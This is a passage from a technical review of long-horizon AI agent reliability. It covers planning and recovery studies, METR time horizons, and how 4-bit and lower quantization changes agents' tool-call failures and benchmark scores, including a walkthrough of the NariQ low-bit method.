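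They conclude that agents seldom recover, since only 3% of the failed runs included new progress after an unhelpful call. But this figure leaves out every run in which the agent recovered and went on to succeed, so it doesn't measure how often agents recover.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, in which they replaced some of the useful tools with broken or misleading ones but always left at least one route to the answer. GPT-5.4's score fell from 51.9% to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest. Tools that failed silently, such as one that returned "tuna" as the status of a refund, did the most harm. Agents coped better with tools that returned an error message.

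Two studies reach different conclusions about when runs go wrong, but their findings may be compatible. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that agents make short-sighted choices early and rarely recover from them, even in settings with no randomness. Comparing where each action would lead before choosing one helped agents stay on a correct path longer and recover from errors. Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task and found no clear difference in tool use during the first half. But Lee's measure records only which tools an agent has used, so it would miss an early call to the right tool with the wrong argument.

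If the drift is gradual, a harness could catch it. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least standard tool use, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. This requires knowing which tools successful runs normally use, so it would suit repeated jobs better than new ones. Lee tested only frontier models, and a small model might fail again after a restart.

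### Supplying the missing skill

A failed run doesn't reveal whether the agent chose a bad plan, lost track of the situation or got distracted by its own history. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, separated these causes by supplying one skill at a time. They built three small games in which a program can work out the best move at any point:

- In ListWorld, the agent removes items from a list, from left to right, until it matches a target.
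- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a particular value, opening one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, it crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes.

ListWorld is harder than it sounds because positions shift after each removal. Suppose the list is 4, 7, 9, 2, 5 and the target is 7, 2. Counting from zero, the 9 starts in position 2. After the agent removes the 4, the 9 is in position 1 and the 2, which has to stay, is in position 2. An agent that still uses the 9's old position deletes the 2 instead and can't put it back.

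Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning, but their thinking mode was off. Success rates fell steeply for both the 8-billion and 32-billion versions as the games got longer. Even where agents almost never finished, more than 60% of their moves were among the best available. They usually chose well, but not consistently enough to get through dozens of moves.

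The researchers then gave the agents three kinds of help. A planning hint described the next step on an optimal path. A state summary gave the current situation, such as the list after all removals so far. Pruning kept the summary and deleted the earlier history. Larger models were given longer games so that all sizes started from similar success rates and could be compared fairly.

Planning hints helped small and large models about equally, which suggests that planning is not the main thing small models lack. State summaries helped the larger models more. Pruning old history helped the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models but made the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models worse, so that history seems to distract the smaller models but provide useful information to the larger ones.

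These are averages over the three games, which have very different demands. Pruning helped most in ListWorld, where every Qwen3 and Gemma 3 model benefited, but it lowered performance in GridWorld. State summaries made the biggest difference in TreeWorld, where an agent has to remember which branches it hasn't opened, and made very little difference in GridWorld.

These results suggest that a harness for an 8-billion-parameter model should keep the history short and state the current situation explicitly. However, the summaries in these games were always correct. In most real work the model would have to write its own, and an error in the summary would affect every later step.

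Evidence from other tasks is mixed on what fails first. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model was less accurate when predicting the next three actions than when predicting only the next one. Most open models did best early in a task and got worse as the history grew, while GPT-5 did best in the middle. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models and found that bad plans and forgotten constraints accounted for a larger share of failures as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues proved that execution errors are enough to ruin a long task, but not that they are the usual reason agents fail.

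### Time horizons of open-weight models

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, based on more than a hundred software tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run.

The latest open-weight model in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 58 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, according to *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong discussion. For GPT-5, added three months earlier, METR gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

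Kimi's two figures are close to what the simple formula predicts. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Kimi, that would be 19 minutes, compared with the measured 15.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits its weights take up more than 500 GB. Two of the log's other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, are also too large for a consumer graphics card. METR evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. These results help little in estimating the time horizon of a model that fits on a laptop.

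In a forum post, louismegatron notes that METR's current data set has no Chinese models and uses the older one to argue that Chinese models can match the best American ones by running each task twice. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But attempts aren't independent, and running a task again helps only when a model sometimes succeeds at it. In Lee's data, 65% of the combinations of model and task failed all three times.

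### Why can a 27-billion-parameter model finish 150 calls?

Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, ran Qwen3.8 27B at full precision on all 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. On average, a task takes an agent about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, and the median context is 92,000 tokens. The model solved 44 tasks (39%) with one attempt at each. Across all attempts, it passed an average of 83% of a task's new tests, so many of the failed attempts were probably close.

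The result doesn't depend on one harness. Kim used Claude Code, while Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, used the much simpler mini-swe-agent and got 40%. Gu and Lin's 8-bit version solved only 5 of 30 tasks, or 17%. Different settings probably contributed to this gap, which is large even given the wide margin of error in a sample of 30. Kim set reasoning effort to the maximum and allowed up to three hours per task.

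If an agent finishes 150-call tasks 39% of the time, the simple formula implies about one fatal error per 160 calls. An agent that was right on 95% of calls would have to repair about seven in eight of its mistakes to match that rate. This is only a rough guide, because DeepSWE tasks differ in difficulty and many calls are harmless. Opening the wrong file, for example, wastes a little time but doesn't damage the project, so the number of decisions that can ruin a task is probably much smaller than 150.

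There are three plausible reasons why this model does so much better than the planning studies would suggest.

**Newer training.** The Qwen models in PlanBench-XL and *LUMINA* are from the 2025 Qwen3 generation, while Qwen3.8 came out in 2026. Command-line tasks provide the best evidence that the newer training matters. Qwen3 32B solved 3.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in results published in February 2026, while Qwen3.8 27B scored 62.6% in Kim's test on 82 tasks from version 2.1. The newer model is slightly smaller, so size can't explain the gain. The harness and tasks weren't identical, but changing the harness changed Qwen3-Coder 30B's score on SWE-bench Verified by only about 17 points, far less than the 59-point gap between these two results.

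Some of the improvement that seems to come from better training may come from thinking. Kim's model used maximum thinking effort, while the agents in *LUMINA* had thinking mode off. In early trials with it on, they did worse because they ran into token limits. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, turning thinking on was enough to stop small models of the same generation from repeating their own mistakes.

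**Test feedback.** A coding agent can run a project's tests after each change, and a failing test often shows where the problem is. The agent can undo a bad edit, as in the library repair, whereas a wrong removal in ListWorld is final. PlanBench-XL provides some evidence that clear feedback matters, since agents handled error messages better than silent failures. But the feedback has to be informative. When Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most models gained less than five points.

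Feedback also helps developers train the model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. It is hard to separate the effects of training from those of feedback, because the tasks that let an agent check its work are also the easiest to train it on.

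Being able to run code doesn't guarantee success on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 frontier models on 46 command-line tasks that took an average of 239 turns. The best model completed 28.3% of the tasks and the average was 6.4%, even though a score of 95% on a task's checks counted as completion. Agents could run only the checks on file formats and simple cases, while hidden checks on harder cases carried most of the marks, so an agent could easily mistake passing the visible checks for finishing the task. A 90-minute limit also cut many runs short.

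**Differences between benchmarks.** Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of PlanBench-XL but only 4.3% of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, so a model's score on one long-task benchmark can be almost useless for predicting its score on another. The number of calls is also a poor measure of difficulty. A PlanBench-XL task takes far fewer calls than a DeepSWE task, but its tools are unfamiliar and mostly hidden. A coding agent uses files and commands that appear throughout its training data.

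Benchmarks also differ in how many failed actions they tolerate. AgentFloor's ten-step limit leaves little or no room for a wasted step in its long plans. But a tight limit can't explain the PlanBench-XL scores, because Qwen3 32B left most of its 100 turns unused. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists the division of credit between model and harness among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. It also leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable an agent will be on long tasks.

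Newer training probably explains most of the difference, because the two Terminal-Bench results compare models of similar size on similar tasks. It is much less clear whether the improvement extends to work that an agent can't check by running something. Testing Qwen3.8 27B on PlanBench-XL would help settle this. If the newer training taught the model to plan and recover in general, it should complete far more tasks than the nine Qwen3 32B completed. If the model depends mainly on running tests, it may not do much better.

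## What does 4-bit quantization do to an agent?

The 27-billion-parameter model that solved 39% of DeepSWE ran at full precision, but most people who run such a model at home will use a 4-bit version. In published tests, 4-bit weights usually have little effect on an agent's final score. But failed tool calls can become much more common even when the score stays the same, which matters when an agent gets few chances to correct itself.

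### Early results and equal memory

Dong and colleagues found in 2025 that 4-bit quantization caused a loss of 1–3% on workflow generation and tool use, but 10–15% on applied tasks such as text games, simulated science experiments and database queries. Their benchmark, ACBench, covers 12 tasks and 15 models, most of them from 2024. They produced the 4-bit weights with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both start by running sample text through the model. As GPTQ rounds weights, it adjusts the ones still to be rounded to make up for the errors. AWQ protects the weights that affect the output most.

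The detailed results vary by task and quantization method. Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 26.5% of its subgoals across the five applied task sets before quantization, 24.0% after GPTQ and 26.6% after AWQ. AWQ more than doubled its progress in one set of games but cut its progress in the science experiments by a third. These sets have only 20 to 90 tasks each, so the 10–15% figure is a poor guide to what any one model will lose. The smaller figure has exceptions too. GPTQ nearly halved Qwen2.5-14B's score for workflow generation, from 0.69 to 0.36, while AWQ left it at 0.69. Both versions have 4-bit weights, so the drop probably came from the GPTQ conversion rather than the number of bits.

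Dong and colleagues also report that compression harms answers in JSON, the structured format of most tool calls, more than answers in plain text. At 4 bits, this depends on the model. After GPTQ quantization, InternLM2.5-7B lost between 6 and 10 points on three of five JSON tests, but Qwen2.5-7B improved on all five.

Dong and colleagues compared full-precision and quantized models at equal memory. Full precision did better when memory could hold only a model of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters at 16 bits. With enough memory for a 7B model at 16 bits, a larger quantized model did better. Qwen2.5-32B at 4 bits needs about 16 GB and scored 0.71 on workflow generation, while the 7B model at 16 bits needs 14 GB and scored 0.44. Most of that gap comes from two of the six task sets, where the 7B model scored near zero although even the 3B model scored above 0.6. On the other four sets, the 32B model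 led by only about 0.05.

More recent results also favour the larger model. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, Qwen3.5 27B at 4 bits (14 GB) succeeded in 19 of 30 runs, and Qwen3.5 9B at 16 bits (18 GB) succeeded in 12.

### Ten comparisons with no clear change in score

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined more than the final score. They ran six models on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Four models did both the shop and telecom tasks and two did only telecom, making ten combinations of model and domain. Each domain has 114 tasks, and the agent attempted each one four times, for 456 episodes per combination at each precision. The same 16-bit model always played the customer, so only the agent's precision changed.

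The table also gives the share of the agent's calls that failed in the way typical of each domain. In the shop, that means asking for a customer or order that doesn't exist. In telecom, it means calling a tool the agent doesn't have.

| | Score, 16-bit (%) | Score, 4-bit (%) | Failing calls, 16-bit (%) | Failing calls, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.5 | 52.1 | 1.78 | 2.19 |
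| Gemma 4 26B | 51.8 | 47.6 | 4.18 | 5.65 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.9 | 60.4 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| **Telecom** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.51 | 38.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.26 | 23.05 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

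None of the changes in score is statistically significant, and five of the ten scores went up. The data rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in seven combinations, but not in the other three, which are all Gemma 4 models. A loss of a few points could therefore have gone undetected almost anywhere in the table.

The change in failing calls is much easier to tell apart from noise. The share of calls that failed rose significantly in two combinations, both in telecom. For Qwen3.5 27B, it rose from about one call in 400 to one in 80. For Gemma 4 31B, it nearly doubled, from 19.5% to 38.3%. The 4-bit Gemma agent also made more calls, so the number of failing calls grew from 649 to 1,646.

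At 8 bits, failing calls did not rise significantly in any combination, and Gemma 4 31B's share in telecom was 17.0%. Jang and colleagues tested nothing between 8 and 4 bits, so their results don't show whether a 5-bit or 6-bit file would have avoided the problem.

### Reaching for the customer's tools

Almost all of Gemma's failing calls in telecom were attempts to use the customer's tools, such as one that runs a speed test on the phone. In one episode, a customer travelling abroad couldn't send picture messages. The 4-bit agent called `can_send_mms`, which only the customer can run, four times in a row, with the same error each time. It then worked out that the phone was on a slow network and had the customer switch to a faster one. When the messages still failed, it called another of the customer's tools six times, which brought it to ten failed calls and ended the episode. On the same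 task, the 16-bit agent asked the customer to run those checks and solved the problem.

Quantization added almost no new kinds of mistake. Only 3 of the 4-bit agent's 1,646 failing calls named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called, and the tools named most often in failing calls were the same at both precisions. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization amplifies the failures a model already has. The evidence for this is strong when failures are grouped by tool name but weaker when they are grouped by task, because the share of failing calls rose by about 17 or 18 points both on tasks where the 16-bit agent had made many failing calls and on tasks where it had made few.

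The count also overstates the number of bad decisions. Of the ten failures in the episode above, two were wrong choices and eight were repetitions. Some of the rise could come from the agent repeating itself more, as small coding agents do when they get stuck.

### The error budget

τ²-bench ends an episode after ten failed calls. A call to a missing tool returns an error and changes nothing else, so an agent can make several and still finish the job. Gemma 4 31B's failed calls in telecom rose from 1.45 per episode to 3.64, and the number of episodes that ended because of the limit rose from 5 to 46 out of 456. In most episodes, though, the limit was loose enough to absorb the extra failures.

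To see what a tighter limit would do, Jang and colleagues went back to the recorded episodes and calculated

*S*(*K*) = episodes that succeeded with at most *K* failed calls ÷ all episodes

The 16-bit agent leads the 4-bit agent by 1.3 points when ten failures are allowed, by 7.5 when five are allowed, and by 16.7 when two are allowed. Going from ten allowed failures to two lowers the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points, to 57%, and the 4-bit agent's by about 25, to 40%.

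A simplified calculation shows why the failure limit matters so much. Suppose every episode has ten calls, and each call fails independently with a probability of 19.5% at 16 bits or 38.3% at 4 bits. A limit of ten failures would never stop either agent. With a limit of two, the 16-bit agent would stay within the limit in 69% of episodes and the 4-bit agent in 20%. The measured gap is smaller because some episodes have many failures and others have none.

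In the other nine combinations, tightening the limit widened the gap by at most 0.2 points. This fits the explanation, since quantization added few failed calls there. But it means the main result depends on one model in one domain. Jang and colleagues note that new runs with a tighter limit would be a better test.

The score barely moved partly because of the limit, and partly because many of the extra failures must have come in episodes the agent would have lost anyway. All 46 episodes that used up their ten failures scored zero, yet the overall score fell by just 1.3 points, or about six episodes.

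Jang and colleagues also argue that quantization did not weaken the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. After at least one failed call, the agent went on to succeed 55% of the time at both precisions. In the repair formula for long tasks, this would mean that quantization lowers the share of correct steps but not the share of mistakes repaired. However, the 4-bit agent made mistakes in many episodes that the 16-bit agent got through without any. Those episodes were probably easier to rescue, so the 4-bit agent's recovery could be somewhat weaker despite the equal rates.

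Hu tested recovery more directly, by making one necessary tool call fail once and work on the next try. On ten tasks that both versions of Qwen2.5-7B could complete without faults, the 4-bit version recovered 50 points more often than the 8-bit version under one prompt and 35 points less often under another. Because the result varied so much with the prompt, neither study can settle whether 4-bit agents recover as well as others.

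### Narrow margins

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. An agent running at temperature 0 takes the token with the highest logit. Rounding the weights shifts all the logits slightly, but the agent's choice changes only if the shifts are large enough to put a different token on top.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts this into a formula. If *m* is the margin at full precision and the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, then

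probability that the choice changes = Φ(−*m* ÷ *σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin of a fifth of *σ* changes 42% of the time. At a margin of *σ* the figure is 16%, at 2*σ* it is 2.3%, and at 4*σ* it is 0.003%.

Jang and colleagues use the same idea to explain their results. When Gemma 4 31B is about to check a customer's network, it rates the customer's tool for doing so almost as likely as the correct next step. It sometimes calls that tool by mistake at 16 bits, and rounding makes the mistake more common. Qwen3.6 27B made only nine such calls in its 456 telecom episodes at 16 bits. It presumably rates the correct step well above the wrong tools, so rounding would rarely change its choice. The shop tasks give the customer no tools, so this mistake can't occur there.

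The logs from these runs don't include the models' logits, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Studies of other kinds of model have measured the margins directly. *The Vulnerability Window* examined reward models, which judge answers, in 30 combinations of model and quantization method. Between 89% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2*σ*. It also tested three general language models as judges. Qwen2.5-7B had narrow margins in 33% of its comparisons and changed 6.4% of its decisions, while Qwen2.5-3B had narrow margins in 90% and changed 37.6%. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), which covers models that choose several tokens at once, about half of the choices with margins below 0.1 changed, as the formula predicts for near ties.

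The margins also depend on the task. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested one small decision model, compressed the same way, on different data. On the kind of data the model was built for, 4% of its decisions had a margin below one, compared with 59% on public test sets, where compression changed many more of its decisions. Quantization may therefore affect the same model much more on some tasks than on others.

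The explanation so far is incomplete, because shifts that average out to zero should correct mistakes as well as cause them. This happened when Qwen2.5-7B acted as a judge. Its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points because almost equal numbers of decisions changed for better and for worse. Gemma's failing calls, however, doubled. Part of the reason is that about 80% of its calls were right to begin with, so it had more correct choices to lose than wrong ones to fix. Repeated calls would also add to the number of failures. It may also matter that rounding happens only once, because the same error is then present every time the agent faces a similar choice and can push it consistently towards the wrong tool.

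That could also explain why the size of the damage is so hard to predict. At 16 bits, Gemma 4 26B called missing tools about as often as the 31-billion-parameter model, but at 4 bits its share rose only to 23%. Qwen3.5 9B started with a higher share than Qwen3.5 27B, but its share fell. So a high error rate at full precision suggests that 4-bit weights may do harm, but can't be used to predict how much. A very low rate suggests that harm is less likely, at least on the same kind of task. The Gemma and Qwen files were also quantized with different recipes, although the Gemma recipe should normally be more accurate because it gives each group of 32 weights its own scale, instead of each group of 128.

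Jang and colleagues found that the gap between the two precisions did not widen over an episode. This counts against the rival explanation that quantized models lose track of their instructions as the conversation grows. The 4-bit agent made these calls at between 1.3 and 2 times the 16-bit agent's rate at every stage, and both agents made fewer of them in the longest contexts.

### When the whole calculation uses 4 bits

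*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) applies the margin argument to written reasoning and finds that quantized models reason longer and make more errors from overthinking. Where the model is uncertain, words that prolong the reasoning are two to four times as likely to be among its top 20 candidates.

Jang and colleagues reduced only the weights to 4 bits and kept the activations, the intermediate values the model computes from the text, at 16. *Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced both to 4 bits, using a format that recent Nvidia chips can process directly. This speeds up the arithmetic, but using it throughout notably reduced accuracy on agent tasks. Reading the prompt at 4 bits and generating the output at 16 recovered most of the lost accuracy.

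Their explanation is that errors in reading can't change the words of the prompt, while an error in generating can produce a wrong tool call that affects everything after it. Most of a long prompt also has little influence on the next token. In a 128,000-token context, about 3% of the tokens received 96% of the model's attention. The method still reads prompts two to three times as fast, which is useful because agents read far more than they write. It doesn't save memory the way ordinary 4-bit weights do, because generating the output requires the full 16-bit model.

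*Precision on Demand* (2026) tries varying a small local model's precision from step to step, using more bits only when the model is uncertain.

### A prompt that repairs bad calls

Since Gemma's mistakes were nearly all of one kind, Jang and colleagues could target them by having the harness check every call before running it. If the tool didn't exist, the harness sent the agent an error message and prompted it for a corrected call, up to three times.

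| Gemma 4 31B, telecom | 16-bit | 16-bit with repair | 4-bit | 4-bit with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to missing tools (%) | 19.5 | 0.4 | 38.3 | 2.9 |
| Failed calls per episode | 1.45 | 0.07 | 3.64 | 0.21 |
| Episodes ended by the limit | 5 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| Score (%) | 66.7 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 71.3 |

With the repair, the 4-bit agent gained 5.9 points, scored higher than the unrepaired 16-bit agent, and needed fewer turns. It may still have tried to call the customer's tools, but the harness now caught those calls before they counted as failures, which for a user is much the same as the agent not making them.

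The gain in score is less certain than the fall in failed calls. Jang and colleagues tried the repair on five models at three precisions, and this gain was the only one of the 15 score changes to reach statistical significance. With that many comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. The data also don't establish that the repair helped the 4-bit agent more than the 16-bit one. With the repair, Gemma 4 26B's score fell by 4.2 points at 4 bits and 2.6 at 16 bits, though neither change was significant.

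A stricter method is constrained decoding, which lets the model generate only tool names on its list. This prevents calls to missing tools. It doesn't ensure that the agent picks the right tool, and it wouldn't prevent the shop agents' typical mistake, looking up the wrong customer.

### The same accuracy by a different route

*Beyond Accuracy* tested four models as coding agents on 115 competition programming problems, three times each. The agents could run their code up to five times before submitting it.

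| Problems solved in 345 attempts | 16-bit | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, without running code | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, after running code | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, total | 39 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, total | 48 | 37 | 38 |
| Devstral Small 24B, total | 16 | 21 | 19 |

With 4-bit AWQ, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 7.8% to 7.3%, but the model no longer solved any problem without testing its code first. Among the problems it solved at both precisions, it now tested its code even on those it had previously solved in one go. This isn't necessarily damage, because the instructions told the agent always to test its code, and the 4-bit version followed that instruction more closely. It ran code about as often per problem as before. But it would probably do worse in a harness that doesn't let it run code.

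Devstral changed in the opposite direction, with attempts to use the tool falling from 42% of cases at 16 bits to 21% after GPTQ. Most of its attempts were malformed at any precision. After quantization, its failures included fewer crashes and more wrong answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* reports no statistically significant loss of accuracy for any model, but with so few solved problems, a real loss could easily fail to reach significance. All three Qwen models solved fewer problems under both quantization methods. The 32-billion-parameter model lost 11 of its 48 solutions under AWQ, a drop that fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.051).

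### When time is the limit

The vulnerability-reproduction study ran each version of a model 30 times, three times on each of ten tasks. It did not limit failed attempts, but stopped each run after two hours.

| Successful runs out of 30 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (mixture of experts) | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 | 21 | – |

Quantization had no consistent effect on the number of successes or tool calls, but it did change the agents' speed. On the four harder tasks, a typical run of Qwen3.5 27B took 46 minutes at 16 bits and 26 minutes at 4 bits. The mixture of experts took about one and a half times as long at 4 bits as at 16, probably because the software had to convert the weights back before each multiplication.

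The 8-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B had the same total number of successes, but the 8-bit version succeeded on four more of the harder tasks and four fewer of the easier ones. Two of the four extra successes depended on speed, because the 16-bit version would have run out of time before writing as many tokens. Quantization can therefore make an agent more capable in practice when time is limited.

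Some of the losses came from omitting a routine precaution. On one task, the 16-bit agent usually set a time limit on the commands it ran, while the 8-bit agent never did, and two of its three runs hung until the harness stopped them. The study suggests that quantization may disrupt habits like this before it affects an agent's reasoning, but this is only a hypothesis. It is based on three runs of each version, and runs hung in the same way with several other configurations.

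### When "nearly lossless" is good enough

When an agent can easily retry, as in the library repair, these results mostly support calling 4-bit weights nearly lossless. But the agent may still need more steps. Gemma 4 31B made 29% more tool calls per telecom episode at 4 bits, which offsets some of the time quantization saves.

The description is misleading if the deployment allows few errors. Suppose a telecom company transfers a customer to a person after the agent's third failed tool call. On Jang and colleagues' figures, Gemma 4 31B would complete about 57% of requests at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, although the two versions score 1.3 points apart on the standard benchmark. A developer can make the same calculation for any agent by running it on typical tasks at both precisions, counting the failed calls in each run, and applying the deployment's limit. If the gap is too large, the options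 include checking calls in the harness or using 8 bits.

A lenient answer parser can also reverse a comparison between precisions. Hu's harness accepted an arithmetic expression where the instructions asked for a number. Under one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B benefited from this far more than the 4-bit version did. It scored 28.3 points higher than the 4-bit version under the lenient rule, but 15 points lower when Hu rescored the same runs strictly. Results from a lenient parser are therefore a poor guide to performance in a system with a strict one.

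The evidence is weakest for actions that can't be undone. The extra calls in the telecom tasks were harmless because the tools weren't available to the agent. A refund for the wrong order would go through the first time and wouldn't count as a failed call. The margin explanation suggests that 4-bit weights would make such mistakes more common wherever the full-precision model already comes close to making them, but none of these studies counted them separately. Kovalenko and Redchych's stricter scoring, which fails a conversation for any destructive call the task didn't require, would be a suitable measure, but they ran all their open-weight models at 16 bits, so the comparison with 4 bits is still missing.

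## Can an agent be quantized below four bits?

An agent can probably be quantized below four bits, but the evidence comes from one model and one method. In November 2026, Kim reported that a version of Qwen3.8 27B with 2.5 bits per weight solved as many DeepSWE tasks as the full-precision model. Other versions of the same size solve about half as many. Most tests that developers use to check quantized models barely show the difference.

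### Why short tests mislead

*Qwen3.8-27B-GSQ-RCO-GGUF* is the download page for four low-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B made by ISTA-DASLab, a laboratory at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. The lab calls the 3.5-bit version "task-lossless", based on tests of competition mathematics (AIME), science questions and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The page gives no results for agents. Unsloth, which makes competing quantized models, tested all four versions on DeepSWE.

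| Bits per weight | AIME 2025 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 85.7 | 45.7 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 85.7 | 40.4 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 84.6 | 29.0 |
| 2.75 | 100 | 82.3 | 28.0 |
| 2.5 | 96.7 | 76.6 | 19.0 |

(The DeepSWE figures are averages over several attempts, which Kim read off Unsloth's chart.)

The 3-bit version shows most clearly that math scores can miss a loss of agentic ability. Kim measured it at 96.9% on two years of AIME problems, compared with 97.7% at full precision, but it solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the full-precision model. Simpler tests are even less informative about this loss. On ISTA-DASLab's average over five sets of short questions, the 2.5-bit version scored slightly higher than the original.

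One reason is that errors compound over a long task. The fall from 45.7 tasks to 29 implies, by the simple formula for a 150-call task, that fatal errors rose from about 0.6% of calls to 0.9%. A test with a single answer per question would almost never catch this increase, which is about one extra fatal error per 330 calls. The other reason is that AIME is too easy for this model. A model that solves nearly every problem can lose some ability before its score drops, while one that solves 40% of its tasks has many tasks near the limit of its ability.

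### How NariQ works

Kim's method, NariQ, first runs the full-precision model as a coding agent on open-source projects. The recorded sessions become the calibration data, the sample text used to decide which rounding errors matter. Kim left out every project that also appears in DeepSWE. Other developers use less agent data for calibration. According to ISTA-DASLab's *Qwen3.8-27B-3Bit-GSQ*, agent trajectories made up 10% of the calibration data for another of the lab's 3-bit versions.

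NariQ then measures how far a quantized version departs from the original:

loss = average over model-written tokens of KL(*p*₁₆ ‖ *p*_q)

Here *p*₁₆ and *p*_q are the probabilities that the 16-bit and quantized versions assign to each possible next token, and KL is the same divergence used in on-policy distillation. Both versions process the whole session, but only the tokens the model generated count towards the loss, as in imitation training. Otherwise, long test logs and file listings could dominate the average.

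The rounding itself uses existing techniques. A random rotation mixes the weights in each block, which spreads out extreme values and makes the weights follow a bell curve. A trellis code then stores them. Ordinary 2-bit rounding gives each weight one of four values. In a trellis code, a weight's value also depends on the bits stored before it, so many more values are possible with the same storage. For bell-curve weights with a variance of 1, no code using *b* bits per weight can have a mean squared error below 2^(−2*b*), which is 0.063 at 2 bits. Trellis codes already reach 0.069. A better code could reduce the error only slightly, so Kim concentrated on how to allocate the bits.

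NariQ finds the sensitive parts of the model by estimating how much of the loss comes from each module, such as one matrix in one layer. The loss is lowest at the original weights and rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. For a single weight with error *e* and curvature *h*, the loss is ½*he*² and its slope is *he*, so the loss is half the error times the slope. NariQ adds this up over a module's weights to get the module's share. Each extra bit cuts the squared error about fourfold, so NariQ can predict the share at other precisions.

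Suppose two modules of equal size add 0.008 and 0.001 to the loss at 3 bits each. Giving the first 4 bits and the second 2 changes their contributions to about 0.002 and 0.004. The total falls from 0.009 to 0.006, and the file stays the same size. NariQ searches for the combination of precisions with the lowest predicted loss within a given size. At 1 bit, the loss rose far more than predicted, so NariQ always gives these layers at least 2 bits.

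NariQ treats the output layer differently because it has a separate row of weights for each of the 248,320 tokens in the vocabulary, and only about 13% of those tokens appear in the text the model wrote during the sessions. NariQ sorts the rows by how likely the model is to predict each token, divides them into 16 bands, and gives more bits to the bands of likelier tokens. In the 3-bit version, this lowered the divergence by 12%. Rare tokens keep 2 bits because cutting them to 1 made the model worse on multilingual text.

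Finally, NariQ adjusts the scales that convert codes back into weights, using 70% coding sessions and 30% general material. An early 2-bit version adjusted on coding sessions alone scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised the score to 86.0%.

The trellis code seems to account for at least as much of the improvement as the agent-specific steps. During development it cut the divergence on agent sessions by a factor of 3.2, and all the later changes together cut it by a further factor of 2.7. But a trellis code isn't enough by itself. EXL3, another format that uses one, solved only 11 DeepSWE tasks at 2.9 bits in Unsloth's tests. Kim didn't run DeepSWE with individual steps removed, so how much each one contributed to the final score is unknown.

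### How much NariQ keeps

| Bits per weight | File size (GB) | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | Average share of new tests passed (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
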